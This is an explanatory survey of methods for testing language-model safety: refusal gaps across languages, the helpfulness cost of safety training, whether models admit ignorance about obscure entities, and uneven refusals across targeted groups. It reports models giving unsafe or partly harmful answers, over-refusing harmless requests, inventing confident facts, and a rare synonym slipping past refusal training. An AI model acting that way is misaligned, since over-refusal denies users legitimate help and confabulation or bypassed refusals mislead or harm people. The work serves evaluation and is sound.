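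The formula predicts results that were not used to fit it. When Zhang and colleagues held out a random fifth of the data, its AUROC was 0.939, against 0.894 for the best simpler method. When they held out a whole language, its AUROC was 0.875, while methods that relied on each language's average did no better than chance. But when they held out a whole model family, a lookup did better than the formula (0.863 against 0.834). The lookup uses only how often other companies' models were safe on the same prompt in the same language, so models from different companies must fail on many of the same combinations of prompt and language.

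None of these terms shows whether the model missed the harm or detected it and answered anyway. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that the second happens in low-resource languages.

### Models that are least safe in English

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations gave their highest rate of unsafe answers in English. For xAI's Grok models together, the rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, the language in which ChatGPT had done so badly three years earlier. Grok's rate was higher in English than in Bengali both without a reasoning step (35.4% and 18.8%) and with one (10.0% and 6.8%).

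Sixteen of the 22 are Grok configurations, four are DeepSeek and two are Claude. Configurations of the same model are not independent evidence, and counting each model once leaves six out of 16, four of them Grok. The GPT models often followed the older pattern, with their worst results in Swahili or Javanese. These results suggest that the language gap depends heavily on the developer, but they do not support the general claim that models are now less safe in English. The 16 models range from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3 Flash. Most are smaller, cheaper models, and none is a flagship model of late 2026.

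An obvious objection is that Grok seemed safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues had another model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers, such as a request for a translation or a reply unrelated to the topic. Across Javanese, Swahili and Bengali they found such signs in 2.2% of answers. Removing these answers changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point:

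| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe rate before correction | Unsafe rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the check counted every refusal as evidence that the model understood the prompt. It would therefore miss a model that refused because it recognised one alarming word and understood nothing else. Testing harmless prompts with the same words would have shown whether this was happening.

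Another possible explanation is that prompts written in English work best in English. To test this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a portion of XSafety, with 53 configurations. English was again the least safe language for 22 of them, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones in that group. They take this as evidence that the result isn't a quirk of Grok on one benchmark, which seems right. It also means that whether a model is least safe in English can depend on which prompts the tester uses.

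The study offers some evidence on whether models refuse through one shared mechanism or many separately learned triggers. Configurations that handled one kind of harm safely tended to handle the others safely too. In a factor analysis, the first factor was 7.4 times as strong as the second on MultiJail but only 3.3 times as strong on XSafety, close to the researchers' minimum of 3 for treating safety as a single quantity. They infer that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. But the correlation is between models, which weakens the inference. A company that trains hard against fraud probably also trains hard against violence, so its models would score well on both even if each harm had its own trigger.

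### What goes wrong with translated prompts

Poor translation explained little of the overall pattern. Prompts with better translations had slightly smaller language-specific gaps, but the correlation was only about −0.10, accounting for roughly 1% of the variation. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translated prompts and found noticeable problems in 11%, even though native speakers had made and checked the dataset.

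A few bad translations can badly distort a result. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car was mistranslated as one about warming a car. The hot-wiring question accounts for the five largest language-specific gaps in the study, in Swahili, Bengali, Thai, Javanese and Korean.

It also weakens one of the study's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps cluster in concrete, physical harms, with theft at the top. The 18 theft entries among the 100 largest gaps have an average *τ* of 4.02, but at least eight of them are the hot-wiring question in different languages. Without those eight, the average falls to about 2.1, slightly below discrimination (2.17), which Zhang and colleagues give as an example of an abstract harm with small gaps. Weapons and property crime are still somewhat higher, at about 2.7. So there may be a real difference between physical and abstract harms,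 but it is much smaller than the reported result suggests.

Accurate translations can fail too. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts with perfect translation scores and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One Bengali prompt asked for an American politician's social security number, an identifier that has no direct equivalent in some countries. Because the sample was small, the researchers treat such mismatches only as a plausible cause of some outliers. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* had reported a related problem in Latvian, where two of the 19 "harmful" prompts that models accepted had become harmless in translation.

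The English originals also include harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as mostly or entirely benign, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses to answer this question gets the same credit for safety as one that refuses a harmful request.

Translating English prompts also limits a test to harms that English speakers thought of. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that translated benchmarks don't adequately represent harms rooted in a particular culture. They cite work in which a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A translated American question about household chemicals would be unlikely to expose that error.

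### Chance, and how to reduce it

A model can answer the same prompt safely on one run and unsafely on another. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened on the most prompts in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, and on the fewest in English. A single run is therefore least reliable in the languages with the least data. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 30% of the time, one run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of all missing it.

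Running each prompt more times doesn't make up for having few prompts, since ten answers to one question still cover only one question. Using the same prompts in both languages gives a more precise comparison from the same number of prompts. For example, if ten of 315 prompts get unsafe answers in both English and Swahili, four only in English and twelve only in Swahili, the unsafe rates are 4.4% and 7.0%, a difference of 2.5 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated samples gives that difference a standard error of 1.8 points. Comparing prompt by prompt reduces it to 1.3, because the ten shared failures cancel out. Even so, the difference would be only weak evidence that Swahili is worse.

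### Results from government institutes and newer models

In 2025, government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran a joint multilingual test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Each full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around safeguards. Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

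For both models, results in the other languages were modestly lower than in English, staying within about 10 to 15%. The shortfall appeared in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in Kiswahili. These figures come from one run per language and a small pool of annotators, and the institutes call them indicative.

The comments from native speakers are more useful than the averages. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, models sometimes opened with a warning, then gave part of the harmful instructions. A grader that checked only the first sentence would count that as a refusal. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, refusals avoided a direct "no", which would seem impolite, so a grader looking for a flat refusal would miss them. Gibberish and invented content were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual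 Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the automated judge in this exercise differed most from the human experts in Japanese and Telugu.

Newer open models range from almost no unsafe answers to a substantial share. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives results for eight of them on translated prompts from a test set called WildGuard. These are the unsafe rates for four of the models in six of the languages:

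| Language | Qwen-27B | gpt-oss | Olmo-32B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.2% | 0.6% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.3% | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| Bengali | 0.3% | 0.4% | 15.6% | 6.8% |
| Albanian | 0.3% | 0.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| Amharic | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

Qwen and gpt-oss have unsafe rates below 1% in every language in the table, so a large gap between languages is not inevitable. Llama does worst in Chinese, which has far more training text than Albanian or Amharic. Olmo scores best in Amharic, the language here with the least text on the web, so a tester should suspect that it did not understand the prompts. Apertus-70B, another model in the comparison, got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts, so its unsafe rate there covers only the remaining answers, which are not a random sample.

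Weak language skills can make a model look safe in other ways. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that read web pages and then answered either in English or in the language of the page. With pages in Igbo and Swahili, smaller models (3 to 14 billion parameters) gave harmful answers 78.6% of the time in English and 65.4% in the page's language. For models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, the rates were nearly equal, at 60.0% and 59.2%. One likely reason for the smaller models' gap is that they wrote Igbo and Swahili too poorly for their answers to be of much use.

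The type of prompt also matters. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that two small models became more likely to refuse in several languages when the harmful request came inside a long role-play. The paper attributes this to the models' weaker grasp of complicated instructions outside English, and recommends reporting results for such prompts separately from those for direct requests. It also notes that non-English scripts need more tokens for the same content, so a fixed length limit cuts off more of the non-English answers, and harmful material near the end may never appear.

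### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Welo Data (2025), a company that sells multilingual training data, ran the widest survey by number of languages. It tested ten models in 79 languages and found that protections in English do not reliably carry over to other languages, according to MultiLingual's *Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer Across Languages*. Model rankings in such a comparison depend a good deal on how the tester scores the answers.

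*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under a range of benchmarks and scoring methods. The ranks of the six most stable models hardly changed, with standard deviations of at most 0.78. Seven models in the middle and lower-middle of the order varied much more, with standard deviations between 1.30 and 2.57. The study was not about languages, but tests across languages have the same problem. A tester can therefore trust that one model is far worse than the rest, but not that one ranks sixth and another eighth.

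Zhang and colleagues' data show a similar effect when languages are included. When they ranked configurations by *θ* instead of the raw unsafe rate, 43% moved at least ten places, partly because *θ* describes safety in English while the raw rate averages over ten languages. Within any single language, the raw rate and the model's fitted ability in that language gave very similar rankings. Ranking models separately for each language that matters to the user is therefore safer than pooling all the languages into one table.

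The measured unsafe rate also depends on which model judges the answers. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the unsafe rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Agreement among three judge models ranged from 0.66 in Javanese to 0.80 in Korean, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A stronger model is not always a better judge. When Wang and colleagues examined 100 answers on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed, ChatGPT had judged 76 correctly, and GPT-4 had mostly labelled safe answers unsafe.

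### What safety costs in other languages

A model could refuse every harmful request in Thai only because it refuses most requests in Thai, including harmless ones. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this problem in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They used harmless questions that sound sensitive, since ordinary questions rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. A low-quality answer in Thai might only mean that the model is poor at Thai, so they compared each of four open models with a copy from which they had removed the direction associated with refusal. The copy has nearly the same language skills but is much less likely to refuse.

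Another model, GPT-5-mini, then picked the more helpful of the two answers. The Safety Cost of a language is the probability that it preferred the altered copy:

*Cost* = P(altered copy preferred over original)

The extra *Cost* for a language is its *Cost* minus the *Cost* in English. For instance, if the judge preferred the copy in 40% of English comparisons and 50% of Korean ones, the extra *Cost* for Korean would be ten points. The researchers also measured the safety benefit in each language, as how many fewer unsafe answers the copy gave to MultiJail than the original did.

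Safety training generally had larger side effects in other languages than in English. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, protection was fairly even across languages, but the side effects were larger outside English. In Llama 3.3, the side effects differed less between languages. Qwen3 seemed to have small side effects in some languages, but only because its safety training had little effect there. Many combinations of model and language had both less protection and larger side effects than English.

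Refusals explain only part of the loss in helpfulness. On the set of questions closest to being harmful, differences in this loss followed differences in refusal. On the other two sets, the original model and the copy refused almost equally often, but the original's answers were still less practical or less complete. For example, somebody asking in Korean how to kill an unresponsive computer process might get a polite, correct reply that leaves out the command, which a count of refusals would miss.

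These results conflict with the 2024 study of European languages, which found no sign that models rejected harmless prompts more often in less-resourced languages. The two are easier to reconcile if much of the loss is in the quality of answers, which that study did not measure. It also used different languages and models. Yoon and colleagues had 300 questions per language for each model, so the standard error of a single estimate near 50% is about three points, and small differences between neighbouring languages could be due to chance. They also assume that removing the refusal direction harms the model's Korean no more than its English. They tested this with ordinary tasks, but anyone repeating the method on a new model would have to test it again.

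### A checklist for a fair test

1. Use the same harmful requests in every language and compare the results prompt by prompt. Add some requests that native speakers wrote themselves, and report these separately because they have no exact English match.

2. Have native speakers check the translations before the test. Ask them whether the request is still harmful and whether it makes sense locally, as well as whether the grammar is right.

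3. Run each prompt about ten times with the settings that real users will have, and allow enough tokens for a complete answer in every script.

4. Give every harmful request a harmless partner with similar vocabulary. If the model refuses both in Swahili but only the harmful one in English, its Swahili refusals are probably a reaction to words.

5. Count refusals, safe partial answers, unsafe answers and failures to understand separately, each as a share of all prompts. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) likewise advises evaluators to interpret refusal separately from unsafe compliance.

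6. Have native speakers grade a sample of answers in each language, including some that the automated judge called safe. If a second judge changes the order of the models, report both orders.

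## How to test whether a model admits ignorance about obscure entities

A model can usually give a famous footballer's date of birth, but it may have learned nothing about a goalkeeper who spent two seasons in a lower league. If asked when he was born, it can answer "I don't know" or invent a date that looks just as reliable as the famous player's. "I don't know" is the safe answer because people who ask about an obscure person often can't check the reply, and an invented answer about something like a criminal record could harm a real person.

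As with harmful requests, a refusal rate means little alone, since a model could plead ignorance about everyone. A tester should sort the answers into correct, wrong and declined, then work out how often the model declined when it did not answer correctly:

*decline share* = declined / (declined + wrong)

If a model gets 20 of 100 questions right, gets 60 wrong and declines 20, its decline share is 20/80, or 25% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. This share is too high if the model could have answered some of the questions it declined. To find these, the tester can repeat each declined question and ask for a best guess. If the guess is right several times in a row, the first reply was an over-refusal.

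### Real names and invented ones

The test needs real entities that range from very popular to very obscure, to show at what point the model stops answering correctly and whether it then declines to answer. It also needs invented entities as controls, because a tester can't be sure what the training data contained about an obscure real poet, but knows that any specific fact the model gives about an invented one is wrong.

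Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, built such a set from Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, all with an article in the Polish Wikipedia. For each kind, Brzezinka sorted 300 entities into ten equal groups (deciles) by their page views over twelve months and added 60 invented names, for a total of 1,440 names.

Convincing invented names are hard to make. Brzezinka's invented names follow the rules of Polish word formation, and searches confirmed that no person or place had them. They also break into about as many tokens as real names, so length doesn't distinguish the two. Even so, a simple classifier that saw only short runs of letters told real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786. A test that uses only invented names would therefore miss a model that declines on some of them because they look odd but still makes up facts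 about a real person with an ordinary name.

### Why pretraining produces guesses

A base model, which has only been pretrained, is bound to get some obscure facts wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a lower limit on its error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no learnable pattern. The limit depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears only once in the data.

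Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about celebrities who each appear several times, and 200 are about people who each appear once. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

We can use these once-seen people to estimate how often a new statement will be about someone not yet in the data. If we draw one more statement from the same source and shuffle all 1,001, each is equally likely to end up last. The last one is about a new person exactly when that person appears only once in the whole pile. The chance that the next statement is about someone new is therefore about 20%. For a new person, the model can only guess among 365 dates, so if it always answers, it will be wrong at least 20% × 364/365 of the time, or just under 20%. The theorem itself includes correction terms and holds with a probability of at least 99%.

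The same reasoning applies to the earlier model of safety data, where the expected singleton rate has the same formula as the unseen mass. Singletons are useful in practice because anyone with the data can count them without knowing the true probabilities.

The argument assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the training data. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it assigns match real frequencies. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets out this second assumption for an earlier version of the bound. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a poor predictor of text in which people mostly state facts. Pretraining therefore discourages this behavior, though post-training can make it possible again.

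The bound also probably doesn't explain why models cite papers that don't exist. If half of all posts about some kind of everyday event appeared only once in the training data, a calibrated model would invent about half of what it wrote about such events. But the titles of publications probably appear many times each, so their singleton rate is low, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* finds no statistical reason that a model must make them up.

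### How a model comes to decline

To decline the right questions, a model needs some internal sign of which facts it has learned. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a sign in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

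The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break each of a model's activations into a few features, each with its own direction. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them did so for all four kinds of entity. The main unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

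These autoencoders came from the base model, but steering with their features also changed the behaviour of the post-trained chat model. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it refuse almost every time. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a non-existent player. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

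Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training reused a mechanism from pretraining. If so, a model that learns to decline questions about some unfamiliar names should also decline questions about unfamiliar names that its post-training examples never mentioned. Knowledge refusal would then fit the shared-mechanism account well, but that wouldn't establish how models refuse harmful requests about rarely mentioned groups.

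Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which declining is the default:

1. A circuit that is on by default pushes the model to say it has too little information to answer.
2. If the question names someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities become active.
3. Those features suppress the default, and the model answers.
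4. An unknown name, such as "Michael Batkin", leaves the default on, and the model declines.

When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin artificially, Claude replied quite consistently that he plays chess.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks facts about the person. The half-familiar name may switch off the default refusal, and the model then makes something up. Anthropic found that this also happens without any intervention. In a model that works this way, inventions might be most common in the middle of the popularity range, with refusals for the rarest names and correct answers for famous ones. A tester can check this by plotting the share of wrong answers in each popularity decile. The study by Ferrando and colleagues provides little evidence on this pattern because it excluded entities about which the model got exactly one fact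 right, many of which are probably half-familiar. Anthropic's account is based on a detailed study of a few prompts, using a method that captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

Not every model declines by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to three small models. Some were about well-known facts, some about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and most about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all of them about later events. On the 153 obscure questions, it was wrong 102 times and never declined. It confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, for example. Nearly all the questions about later events mention a year, which seems to trigger Qwen's refusals. A test made up of recent events would therefore greatly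 overstate how readily this model admits ignorance.

Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer, which fits the default-refusal account much better. On PopQA, a question set with many unpopular entities, it declined 62.9% of questions, while Qwen declined 1.7%. Kazei suggests that post-training sets the default. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage in which Meta found questions the model confidently got wrong and trained it to decline them. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar stage. This explanation is plausible, but the model families differ in many other ways, and Kazei tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

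In Kazei's experiment, Qwen was steered strongly towards refusal on a set of questions it had got wrong. Every answer then began with typical refusal wording, such as "As of", but only 30% ended as refusals. Most of the others went on to answer the question, so a grader has to read past the opening, as in the multilingual tests.

### Familiarity without refusal

Brzezinka's twelve models come from four families. Bielik is a Polish family, and the PLLuM models were further pretrained on Polish text. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 are multilingual, with no special focus on Polish. Brzezinka collected five answers from the largest model in each family about each of 240 real and 80 invented entities. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers about real entities.

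| Model | Correct in most-viewed decile | Declined, real entities | Declined, invented entities | AUROC of familiarity probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0.93 |
| PLLuM-12B | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% of those it answered | 44% | 62% | 0.87 |

Bielik's share of correct answers rose steadily from 6% in the least-viewed decile to 68% in the most-viewed one. It never declined to answer, so the rest of its answers were wrong, about 94% in the bottom decile and a third in the top. Qwen3-14B invented answers at nearly every level of popularity. It answered five times per entity, and most of those answers were right for only 7 of the 240 real entities. Each decile has only 24 entities, so a single figure could easily be off by ten percentage points, but Bielik's rise is far larger than that.

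The last column of the table covers a probe that Brzezinka trained to tell real entities from invented ones, using the activations at the end of the question, before the model writes anything. It worked well in all four models, including the three that never declined to answer. Spelling alone could account for some of this, since the letter-based classifier reached 0.786. Still, the results suggest that these models have a usable signal of unfamiliarity and that their post-training never taught them to act on it.

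More training text strengthened the signal but didn't make PLLuM-12B decline to answer. Further pretraining on Polish raised the correlation between a probe's scores and the page views of real entities from 0.10, in the model on which PLLuM-12B is based, to 0.28. In a second PLLuM model, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36. PLLuM-12B never declined in the 1,600 times it was asked. Asking in English while keeping the Polish name didn't strengthen the signal in Gemma, so Gemma's difficulty was with the entities rather than with Polish questions.

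Gemma was the only one of the four models to decline to answer, and it did so mostly for people. It declined 52% to 64% of the time for athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time for cities. A test that asked only about people or only about cities would therefore give a misleading picture of how often Gemma admits ignorance.

The scoring understated how often Gemma was wrong, because the judge could only label responses correct or incorrect and marked many refusals as correct. (The paper gives the share of refusals marked correct as about 88% in one place, but its counts elsewhere imply 60%.) Under this scoring, Gemma was mostly wrong about 60% of entities. Among the entities it actually answered questions about, the figure was 90%.

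Brzezinka also steered Gemma, using an older set of 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. The familiarity direction was the average activation for the well-known athletes minus the average for the other two groups. Steering against it raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering along it lowered refusals about the obscure and invented ones from 73% to 0%, and Gemma wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. Steering equally hard along random directions never produced a refusal and wrecked the text.

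Without steering, Gemma declined 81% of questions about obscure real athletes and 64% about invented ones. If partly familiar names were causing Gemma to answer when it should decline, it would probably have declined less often for the real athletes. The difference could be due to chance, since each group had only 42 athletes, but it means that the refusal rate for invented names is a poor substitute for the rate for obscure real names.

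The steering result covers one model and one kind of entity. Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to build it, and applied the steering at every token of the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control Gemma's refusals, but not that it normally does. It is unknown whether the same steering could make Bielik or Qwen start declining to answer.

Testers who can't see a model's activations can ask the same question five times and measure how much the answers disagree in meaning. In the three models that never declined to answer, this measure separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81. However, it misses a made-up answer that the model repeats every time.

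### Cautious models and fluent inventors

Testing only small open models teaches us little about the systems most people use. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested 36 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model what it knew about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities, and told it to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the name. A judge gave credit only for a specific, true fact that wasn't already in the question. An entity's score, called NameRank, is the share of models that earned credit for it.

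One group of models often replied "unknown", while the other never did and always produced a confident biography. Both groups got almost no credit for invented people, because there was nothing true to say about them. The little credit given went mostly to smaller open models. A test that reports only correct answers would therefore give both groups the same score on these names.

Averages across all 36 models show how far refusals lag behind ignorance. Li and Shi also asked about 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, sorted by page views in their first year. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the other two:

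| Page-view decile | Gave a specific true fact | Declined | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fewest views) | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| 4 | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| 7 | 83% | 4% | 13% |
| 10 (most views) | 95% | 1% | 4% |

For the least-viewed events, models showed no specific knowledge in 39% of answers but declined in only 12%. Some of the other 27% were vague instead of false, so 27% isn't the rate at which models invented facts. The prompt offered "unknown" as an answer, which ordinary users don't do, so models probably decline less often in normal use.

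Three of the stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were good at spotting invented names when comparing them with real ones. Li and Shi asked each model which of two entities it knew more about. In 684 pairs of an invented entity and one the model knew, the models picked the invented one once.

A harder comparison used pairs in which the model knew only the less famous entity. The models claimed to know the more famous one better in at most 9% of these cases and abstained in 35 to 64%. This is mildly reassuring about half-familiar names, but each model had only 14 to 69 such pairs, and choosing between two names is easier than deciding whether to answer a direct question about one.

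The same study shows that page views track recognition by the models better for some kinds of entity than for others. The correlation was 0.86 for athletes and 0.83 for actors, but 0.20 for open-source software, 0.11 for computer science professors and 0.05 for lesser-known researchers. Two thirds of all the entities had no English Wikipedia article, and so no page views to count. Brzezinka's deciles are therefore probably more reliable for athletes than for writers, and like any page-view ranking they leave out everyone without an article. For scientists or software, a tester would do better to rank entities by how many of the 36 models recognise them, or by how often an open corpus mentions them.

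## How to test refusals for rarely mentioned groups, unusual names and narrow topics

A model can acknowledge having little information about an obscure religion and still write an insulting essay about its followers. To test whether it refuses harmful requests about unfamiliar things, a tester can keep the request the same and change only the group it attacks, the name it uses for something forbidden, or how narrow the topic is. The shared-mechanism account predicts that the refusal rate will hardly change, as long as the model can recognize what the request is about.

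### The same insult aimed at different groups

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted 800 hateful requests from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, leaving a blank in each for the target group. One was a request for an essay on why members of the group shouldn't have significant roles in technology firms. They filled each blank with each of 41 groups (21 nationalities, ten religions, five genders and five sexual orientations) and gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

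| Attribute | Highest refusal rates | Lowest refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists, often followed by atheists and Christians |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |

For sexual orientation, every model complied most often with requests targeting heterosexual people, but the best-protected group differed between models. Some of the best-protected nationalities also differed. They included Chinese and Iranian people in GPT-4o, and Ethiopian and Congolese people in Llama.

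The size of the differences also depended on the model. Cramér's V measures how strongly two things are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Calculated from the study's test statistics, V between gender and type of response was about 0.33 in Llama but 0.04 in GPT-4o, where the difference was not statistically significant. For nationality, V ranged from about 0.16 to 0.23 across the models.

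Pretraining frequency does not explain this pattern. Taoists surely appear in much less English text than Christians do, yet refusal rates were low for both. The phrase "transgender men" can't be more common than the word "men", since it contains that word, but most of the models refused it more often. Americans must be among the most frequently mentioned groups, and they had some of the least protection.

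The frequency of each group in the safety data fits the results better. People who write safety examples probably concentrate on groups that attract a lot of hatred online, so the data would contain many examples about Jews, Muslims and transgender people and few about Taoists or Canadians. However, Khorramrouz and Levy did not count either kind of frequency or investigate what caused the differences.

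The coverage explanation also doesn't easily account for Llama's results on Congolese people, since few safety examples probably mention them. Llama may have generalized from examples of racism against other Africans, but then it is unclear why it didn't generalize from attacks on other religions to Taoists. Until somebody measures which groups are "close" to the training examples, the explanation can be made to fit almost any result.

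The models may also be treating some insults as more harmful than others. Even with identical template wording, an essay against a persecuted minority may do more damage than one against Americans, and a developer may want the model to account for this. That could explain the low refusal rates for men and Americans. It explains the result for Taoists less well, since they are a small minority in most English-speaking countries, though they are seldom a target of hatred there.

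Olmo 3 would allow a direct test, because Ai2 has published both its pretraining data and its safety prompts. A tester could count how often each group appears in each and fit this model to the answers:

log-odds of refusal = *t* + *a* × log(pretraining mentions) + *b* × log(1 + safety examples)

The constant *t* is separate for each template because some requests are more obviously hateful than others. If coverage matters and pretraining frequency doesn't, *b* will be clearly positive and *a* close to zero. The two counts differ only between groups, so 41 groups provide just 41 independent data points however many templates there are, and adding groups would help more than adding templates. The tester would also need new templates, since WildGuardMix is one of the datasets used to train Olmo 3.

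Khorramrouz and Levy also put 24 combinations of groups, such as Mexican men, into 400 of the templates. Adding a transgender identity to a religion or nationality often raised the refusal rate considerably, to about the level for transgender people alone. This is some evidence that rarity itself does not weaken refusals, since a phrase like "Taoist transgender women" is far rarer than "transgender women". The models seem to respond to whichever part of the description they have learned to protect. Combining two well-protected groups usually gave a refusal rate between the rates for each group alone.

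The refusal rates are more reliable than the rest of the scoring. Khorramrouz and Levy first searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, then had each model classify its own remaining answers. The resulting labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on outright refusals, but poorly on whether an answer complied fully or with a disclaimer. Testers can merge those last two categories with little loss, because an essay that attacks the group is harmful even if it opens with a warning.

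Testers should record whether each refusal came from the model or from a separate safety filter. The researchers ran Gemini with its adjustable filter off, then with the filter set to block only content that was very probably unsafe. With the filter on, the overall mix of responses hardly changed, but the test statistic for differences between groups roughly doubled for all four attributes, rising from 839 to 1,615 for nationality. Some of the unevenness that users see may therefore come from the filter, which the developer would have to fix separately from the model.

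### A rare name for a familiar thing

The *Modal Aphasia* experiment tests whether a model trained to refuse requests for a familiar thing still refuses when the request uses an unfamiliar name. Researchers at ETH Zurich used feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden images. They first taught Janus-Pro, an open 7-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten results on Google. They then trained it to refuse 110 requests for feet and accept 110 other requests. The refusal examples included misspellings of the ordinary words for feet but not the rare phrase.

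Across three training runs, the models refused an average of 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of requests that used the rare phrase. They never refused to draw a permitted object. Two of the models never refused the rare phrase, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. All three had the same training recipe and differed only in the random seed. Retraining a model can therefore change how often it refuses requests that use rare names, and a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

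Most evidence about rare concepts is correlational, because researchers seldom control what a model learns. In this experiment, the researchers taught the models the phrase themselves, could check that it produced pictures of feet, and knew that the refusal examples left it out. The gap was therefore not due to ignorance of the phrase. Refusal training also left the models able to draw feet. It taught them to refuse requests that used one name for feet, and this mostly did not carry over to the other name.

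The experiment does not separate frequency in pretraining from coverage in the refusal examples, though. The ordinary word was both common in pretraining and present in the refusal examples, and the rare phrase was neither. Testing a common synonym that the refusal examples omit and a rare phrase that they include would separate the two factors. If models answered requests containing the omitted synonym but refused those containing the included phrase, that would suggest that coverage, rather than pretraining frequency, explains the difference.

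This result is limited evidence about chatbots because Janus-Pro learned the phrase from pictures but decided whether to refuse from text, before drawing anything. In another experiment in the same paper, models learned to draw 600 invented people from their names, but did little better than guess when asked in writing about a person's hair or eye colour. Janus-Pro may likewise have been able to draw a secondary balance unit without connecting the phrase to the word "feet". A chatbot that has read a regional or technical term in thousands of sentences is much more likely to make that connection.

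Some evidence suggests that unusual wording matters for chatbots too. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that all eight models in one test complied with more harmful requests when the wording was technical. Before testing an unusual name, a tester should ask the model in a separate conversation what the name means, and leave out names the model can't explain.

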